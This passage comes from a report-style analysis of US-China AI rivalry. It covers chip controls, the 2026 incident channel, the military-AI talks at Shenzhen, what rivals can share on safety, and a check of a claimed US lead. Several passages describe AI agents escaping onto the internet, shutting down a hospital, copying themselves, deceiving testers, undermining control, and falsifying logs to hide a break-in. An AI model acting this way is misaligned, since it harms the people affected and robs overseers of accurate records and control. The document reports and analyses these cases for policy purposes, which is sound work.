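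Sacks also attacked the plan. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed his response under two questions: whether product liability could work instead, and how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Amodei also expects AI to cure diseases, so he cannot dismiss that setback. As a venture capitalist, Sacks has interests of his own, since investors in AI companies can lose money if development slows.

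The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that Anthropic's competitors supported the plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed it. They would have little reason to help Anthropic keep its lead over them. All four companies might still benefit from rules that kept out newcomers, which is a reason for governments to write the rules. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

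The New Indian Express also sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than the United States does. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations.

It is harder to explain why China would cooperate with a country trying to hold it back. The New Indian Express draws on the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Taking away its chips does not have that effect. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up an incident hotline with China while the chip controls were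 in force, so restrictions have not ruled out all cooperation. But a hotline would require much less of China than slowing down would.

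## Can the two countries cooperate on AI safety while they compete?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks on and off since 2023, while the United States repeatedly tightened its chip controls. They have endorsed general statements, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They have not announced any limits on AI that either side could verify.

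### Talks before 2026

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed its declaration. It said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised cooperation, but it created no obligations. The next day several leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed plans to test models before release.

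American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither offered a way to check compliance.

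Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together computer scientists and policy advisers, mainly from China, the United States and Canada, since 2023. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the statement from the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, called for safety assurances from developers, limits on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design. Its signatories said that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, whereas earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did Andrew Yao, Fu Ying, Dan Hendrycks and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Concordia's chief executive also signed, so the *Special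 Edition* is a participant's account of the meeting.

These meetings don't bind any government, but some participants have access to people in power. Hinton met a member of the Politburo before that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai and a vice-minister of science during it. Concordia also helped run a private workshop there on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, with partners including Oxford, Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed on a channel for much the same purpose, though no public evidence shows that the workshop contributed to it.

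At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Two of its three aims, sharing the benefits of AI and helping poorer countries catch up, are mainly economic. The third is coordinated governance. An action plan was more relevant to safety, since it called for countries to share information about threats and recognise each other's safety tests. But the plan was issued by the conference, not the central government, and Concordia AI could find no public body responsible for carrying it out.

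### The September 2026 agreement

The 2026 agreement grew out of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic consultations in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent led the American side and concentrated on creating an incident channel. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reported. Neither government gains from these threats, so they are easier to discuss than the two countries' military uses of AI.

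Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents. Their published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other, are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", meaning AI in general, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China kept "AI" in its own text. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

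Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) put the AI dialogue seventh on China's list. It also reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter in an AI emergency, though Xinhua's text does not connect it to AI.

The leaders described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi, in Washington, spoke of keeping AI's development under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The texts left out which incidents would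 count, what each side would tell the other and which agencies would run the channel.

Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. If they do, that exchange will be the most useful part of the agreement, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

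### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Earlier that day Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

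Trump's position allows for a channel between the two governments, because a channel would not regulate anyone. But it is hard to reconcile with a worldwide framework of the kind Carney wants, and it makes the United States unlikely to join a Shanghai-based organisation that coordinates AI governance.

The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from Voice of America (VOA). The US government funds VOA, so the broadcaster had no obvious reason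 to play the agreement down.

The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. It attributes this view only to Xi, includes no reply from Trump, and does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the American government had not published its own account a day after the meeting.

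| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round after September | By November | In November |
| "Super intelligence" as a term | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| AI at Shenzhen | Humans always involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

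Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since his version fits what Chinese officials had been saying about military AI all year. But a spoken agreement that only one side has described is easy to abandon and weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments wrote down.

It's also unclear what the agreement forbids. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor can react. A rule that humans must take part in "any military decisions" would ban this, while a rule about "major military actions" probably would not. Even when a human must take part, an officer who has five seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI partly so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Without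 defined limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had said how it would monitor compliance.

Journalists had also expected the leaders to settle the incident channel's details in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's report nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview gives any. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The business AsiaOne lists for that meeting concerns tariffs and the trade truce.

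### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint work between rivals on AI safety would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol here is an agreed procedure, such as the steps a company follows when a model fails a safety test.

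Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Suppose the two countries agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof of what the other's data centres had been doing, without revealing its own models. Neither would trust a checking device that the other had designed in secret, since it might also be used for spying. Publishing the device's design is therefore an advantage, which is unusual in military technology. Letting the other side's inspectors into a working data centre is riskier, because they could learn how it is built or tamper with it.

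Even a country determined to win the race has a reason to support this research, because after building AGI it would still need to check whether its rival was catching up, and methods for checking take time to develop.

Two governments could safely share only some of their methods for testing models. They could agree on how many attempts a model gets, whether testers turn off its safeguards, and how to record the results. Sharing the test questions is more dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one. A developer could also train a model on the questions so that it passes, which would make the test useless. A rival could learn from detailed results which of the other side's models are best at hacking, and where they fail.

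A lot of safety research also makes models more useful. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to get models to do what people want, and it helped turn them into commercial products. A method that kept an AI agent working reliably for a week would make it both safer and more valuable. Competing governments will probably keep such methods to themselves, along with model weights and the details of how they train their best models. This limits cooperation on loss of control, where the most valuable technique one country could share might also improve the other's products.

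### How an incident report would work

The two governments have come closest to a working arrangement on incident reporting. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet and shuts down a hospital's computers in Chengdu. Chinese officials see an attack coming from the United States and have to decide whether it was deliberate.

The American government can warn China about a serious AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. China already has such rules for serious cybersecurity incidents, but they might not cover an AI agent that misbehaves inside a laboratory. Triolo also expects that each government will need technical staff for this work, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions.

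The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. The Chengdu case would meet both thresholds. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would meet Triolo's but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it requires telling a rival about many embarrassing failures, and companies would lobby against it.

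The message could be short. Chinese officials would need to know when the agent got out, which internet addresses it was using, whether it was still running and how to block it. They would also want a statement that nobody had ordered the attack. They would not need the model's weights, its training methods or an explanation of how it escaped.

Even a short message could reveal sensitive information. If the agent had used an unrepaired software flaw, describing the flaw would help Chinese hackers find it. A report might show that an American company had an unreleased model that was very good at hacking, and its timing would show how quickly the American government notices such incidents. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two sides could reduce the risk by describing an incident's effects before its causes, and by withholding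 details of a flaw until the software's owner has fixed it.

The victim of an incident like this one can do some of the checking. The hospital would have records of the intrusion, and Chinese investigators could compare them with the American message. If they traced an attack to an American laboratory that had reported nothing, they would know that the United States had either failed to report the attack or not known about it. Tracing an attack can take months, though, and OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government could also order an attack and then report it as an accident. Its rival might believe one such report, but would soon stop believing them if the accidents kept benefiting the government that reported them.

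Neither country could check whether the other was reporting incidents that stayed inside its own borders. If a Chinese model deceived its testers in Hangzhou, or an American one copied itself around a company's own network in San Francisco, no foreign victim would have any records. These incidents may be the best evidence about the danger of losing control. A channel for reporting incidents would therefore be better at preventing a war over a misunderstood attack than at showing how safe the other country's laboratories are.

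Berkowitz notes that some journalists and officials compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison fits incidents that touch nuclear command systems, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks should reach both leaders quickly. For most incidents, engineers who can read the other side's logs would be more useful than the leaders.

### Leverage or trust?

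Anthropic argues that engagement works best when the United States has a large lead. A Chinese government that still expects to catch up has a reason to refuse limits, since they might stop it just before it succeeds. If it had no hope of catching up, it might accept a deal, as Aschenbrenner expects. Chris McGuire, who also favours strict chip controls, said at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the two countries can achieve given their relationship.

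Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), argues that restriction destroys the trust engagement needs. CICIR is a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. The Chinese government wants the chip controls lifted, so Liu's position suits his government, as Anthropic's suits the company. Other Chinese scholars agree with him in part. After the new rules on renting chips, He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington had to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

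Events in November 2026 were a small test of both theories. The American government announced those rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the new restriction did not end the talks. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times, and he repeated his call for more communication about AI risks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Xi values his relationship with Trump because he fears further controls, which would give the United States some leverage.

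But a government can have leverage without using it for safety. To trade chips for a safety commitment, the United States would have to be willing to relax some of its controls, and the accounts of the two autumn meetings describe no such offer. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the proper chip restrictions would be in place and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If China's leaders conclude that the controls will stay whatever they do about safety, the controls give them no reason to do more.

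A large lead also changes what the leading country wants. Trump already cites the American lead as a reason not to add guardrails. A bigger lead might make him feel safe enough to accept some, or convince him that he had more to lose. China would worry that an agreement made while it was far behind would keep it there. Anthropic's theory explains why a weaker China might want a deal, but it doesn't explain why a stronger America would offer terms China could accept.

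Liu's argument is weakest when applied to the incident channel, because each government would rather explain an accident than have the other retaliate. It is stronger when applied to an agreement to slow AI down, because a country that kept the agreement while its rival cheated could fall behind permanently, and nobody yet has a tested way to detect the cheating. Better verification would reduce the trust required, so research on it is worth doing whichever theory is right.

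The two countries can cooperate in some useful ways without striking a deal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. If Chinese officials learned from American tests that a certain kind of agent tends to escape, they could tighten their own rules to protect themselves without having to trust any American promise.

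## How can claims about a rival's AI be checked?

Most people cannot check for themselves what a rival country is doing with AI. They rely on executives, officials and journalists, many of whom want a particular policy, and a claim can change a lot as it passes from one to another.

Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, spoke about China's new AI plan in November 2017. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), records Schmidt saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, and that this was the Chinese government's timetable. Asked for his own forecast, he said the American lead would last five more years, after which the two countries would "possibly" be level. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025,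 Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented the government's ambition as his prediction. Schmidt had already exaggerated the plan, which aimed only for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025.

### Where the errors come from

An accurate quotation can still mislead. Someone who reads only the clause on AGI in China's five-year plan, and not the chapters on industry, will misunderstand the plan even if the translation is good. Developers also select evidence. DeepSeek's own benchmark scores put V4 Pro two months behind American models, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind.

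State media are a good source for what a government wants people to hear. If Xinhua reports that Xi Jinping called for human control of AI, he almost certainly did, but that doesn't show that Chinese laboratories have their models under control. White House statements have the same limits. Readers can learn more by comparing the two governments' accounts of the same event. Both announced an AI incident channel in September 2026, so they probably did agree on one. Only the American side has described an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen, so that claim is less certain.

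Secrecy makes many disputes impossible to settle. American companies hold the account records behind their accusations of distillation, and Chinese companies rarely publish what their safety tests find. Readers can then take the lack of evidence to mean either that nothing is happening or that it is well concealed.

Claims about what a country thinks can also hide disagreement within it. In China, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek wants to build AGI, while Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that bigger language models are the way to get there. A quotation from either man shows only his own view. In the United States, Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia opposes them.

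### Who gains from the story of a race?

The most detailed work on this question is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the history of what technology companies said about China, and compares it with the policies they wanted and the money they received. Lu also wrote an article based largely on the paper, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, for Transformer, the AI news site that Hashim edits. The paper and the article therefore count as one piece of evidence.

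Companies have cited the Chinese threat for very different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, cited China when they asked the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

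According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Nine years later, there is no public sign of such a project.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The policies of the two most recent administrations support her claim. The Biden administration used the race to justify keeping chips from China, partly because some officials thought AGI was near. The Trump administration has used it to justify selling American technology around the world, and one of its advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea that AGI is imminent harmful and wrong. If the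 same race can be used to justify both policies, pointing to it does little to show which one is right.

This research shows that companies talked about China to promote policies that then benefited them. It doesn't show that the companies knew their claims were false, or that officials would have acted differently without those claims. Lu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls came from research institutes rather than companies that sell chips.

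The critics have connections too. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and pays for Lu's post as a journalist. It has also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that Lu says shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses all this. Much of the criticism also comes from one scholar, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, the essay in The Wire China and a book chapter on the same theme. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Counting these as separate findings would overstate the amount of evidence.

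### Chip sellers and Chinese officials

Nvidia calls the export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. It has a lot of money at stake. When the US government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, the company wrote off billions of dollars of inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposes tighter controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that hardware controls have reached the limit of what is profitable for American technology companies, which now want foreign markets.

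The write-off is good evidence that the controls cost Nvidia sales, but not that they help Huawei more than they hurt Chinese AI developers, as Nvidia also claims. Testing that second claim requires estimating how many chips Huawei can make and whether it would make fewer if Nvidia could sell freely. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress have tried to estimate both, and their results mostly count against Nvidia's claim.

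Chinese officials who call the controls futile have an interest in getting them lifted. Anthropic says that in China this argument comes mainly from officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence American policy. China has also threatened countermeasures over the controls, which it would have less reason to do if it thought they were useless. It might still object on principle, or believe that the controls hurt now but will fail in the long run.

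DeepSeek's chief executive has contradicted the officials, saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him in a debate at Johns Hopkins University to support her argument that chip controls work, IT Brief UK reports. His remark is still useful evidence because it goes against his own government's position, although a company that wants more chips may overstate the shortage.

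Anthropic dismisses Chinese state media when they call the controls futile, but cites an article in a state-owned outlet that described distillation as the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend. This difference in treatment is reasonable if the article was an embarrassing admission, because people seldom invent facts that make their own side look bad. But the writer might have exaggerated the problem to shame Chinese companies into doing more original research.

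### What an interest proves

A source's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and often suggests what to check first. For Anthropic, that might be whether it has left out evidence that Chinese laboratories can manage with fewer chips. For Nvidia, it might be whether Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia suggests.

A claim that benefits the people promoting it can still be true, and companies often know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic supported its case for controls by citing McGuire's estimate that Huawei would make 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI then reached a similar figure by a different method, so Anthropic's motive for citing the estimate hardly matters.

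Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He gains if his argument persuades other people to buy the same shares. But he loses if AI disappoints, so the fund is some evidence that he believes what he wrote, though he could still be wrong.

### Cold War estimates

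American intelligence agencies badly overestimated Soviet forces twice in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past more than once, which made the fleet look larger than it was. American analysts later predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped show that this "bomber gap" did not exist.

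After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, official US estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was fewer than the United States had.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, underestimating Soviet progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. Spies in the Manhattan Project had given them designs, so they did not have to solve every problem themselves.

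Warnings about a rival are therefore not always exaggerated. The two overestimates lasted until analysts could count the weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count. Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has and find its large data centres, but they can judge only roughly how good its models are from this evidence. The atomic bomb is the more worrying precedent for AI, because a stolen model could save a rival even more work than stolen bomb designs.

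In his 2017 speech, Schmidt cited Sputnik as a useful fright because it led to the creation of NASA. He said he didn't care whether fear or a desire to lead made the country invest in AI. He did not mention that Sputnik also led to the missile gap.

### Past forecasts about Chinese AI

Here are four dated judgements and what happened afterwards:

| Date | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: the two countries may be level in five years | Too high. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baidu's version was not ready until the following March |
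| 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is two or three years ahead | Too low. By Epoch AI's measure, the lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023 |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is falling behind China | Wrong so far. American models have stayed ahead |
| December 2025 | Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology: China is behind, "but not by years" | Right so far. The lag was about six to eight months in mid-2026 |

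Schmidt changed his mind by more than two years within 2024. Eric Schmidt's website carries an interview in which he puts China two to three years behind, a judgement he had formed on his first visit there in three years. Analytics India Magazine quotes him calling a lead of that size "an eternity". By November, when The Harvard Crimson (2024) covered his talk at the university, he thought China had overtaken the United States, partly thanks to subsidies and more electricity. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted that his earlier estimate had been wrong and said that new Chinese models had caught up or nearly so. A year later he was pessimistic about China again, this time because he doubted that it could pay for its plans, as Jiang reported in *Can China fund its AI ambitions?*

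To his credit, he admitted the mistake, but neither of his 2024 estimates was close to the measured lag, which averaged about seven months over this period. Wang did better in an annual letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, but he wrote more than a year later and had more Chinese models to judge from. Three of the four judgements come from one man, so the table can't show whether experts in general expect too much or too little of China.

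Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma. If China's government starts racing to AGI, people who said in 2024 that it was already doing so will look right, even if they were wrong at the time.

### Testing the claim of a 12-to-24-month lead

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies acted at once to stop China from getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but its claim is easier to check than most because it includes a number and a date.

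Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which agrees with the independent estimates. Only this starting point rests on measurements. The figures Anthropic cites for future computing power are other people's projections from companies' plans. It also cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

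That figure allows a rough check of the 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress equates 16 times the compute, or four doublings, with a lead of 13 months, which is about three and a quarter months per doubling. At that rate, 11 times the compute, or about three and a half doublings, would give a lead of about 11 months. McGuire estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every six months, which would give a lead of about 21 months.

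| Lead | Compute advantage needed, Institute for Progress's rate | Compute advantage needed, McGuire's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 times | 4 times |
| 18 months | 46 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 167 times | 16 times |

The low end of Anthropic's range is plausible at either rate. The high end would require an enormous compute advantage at the Institute for Progress's rate, which is probably the better one because it accounts for improving methods. The comparison is rough because 11 times is an estimate for all American compute, while the institute's rate is for training alone.

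Anthropic also assumes that the government would enforce the new rules, that Chinese developers could not make up for lost chips with better methods, and that a lead would last. It bases the last two assumptions on its argument that an advantage in compute compounds.

Arbel and Tokson give reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. They argue that competitors learned from OpenAI's release itself that the approach worked and was worth copying, and that no export control could have prevented this. They also expect diminishing returns when AI improves itself, so that a follower would soon catch up once its own AI could improve itself too.

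Some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and people who change jobs. Anthropic's claim in effect assumes that a lead in AI models can last as long as the lead in the machines that make the chips. R1 is only one case, but the lag was still well under a year in mid-2026.

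The claim could be tested at the end of 2028. Independent testers would take the best Chinese model and find the first American model that was equally good. The lead would be at least 12 months if that American model had come out by December 2027, and at least 24 months if it had come out by December 2026. The testers should use private questions, and neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, should choose them. A similar test a year earlier would help show whether the lead was lasting.

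The result would mean different things depending on what the government had done by then:

| | Lag of 12 months or more | Lag of less than 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation mostly stopped | Supports the claim | Counts strongly against it |
| They continued much as before | The lead grew for some other reason | No test, because the condition was not met |

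Someone would need to define "mostly stopped" in advance, or Anthropic could blame weak enforcement for any disappointing result. One measure could be the share of China's compute that is smuggled or rented abroad, which the Institute for Progress put at 46 per cent in October 2026. The November rule on foreign data centres should reduce the rented part, but approvals for nearly 900,000 chips in six months could undo some of the rule's effect by letting China buy what it used to rent.

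China's measured lag could also grow while its real lag stays the same. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If they also stop letting outsiders use those models, testers will have only older ones to examine.
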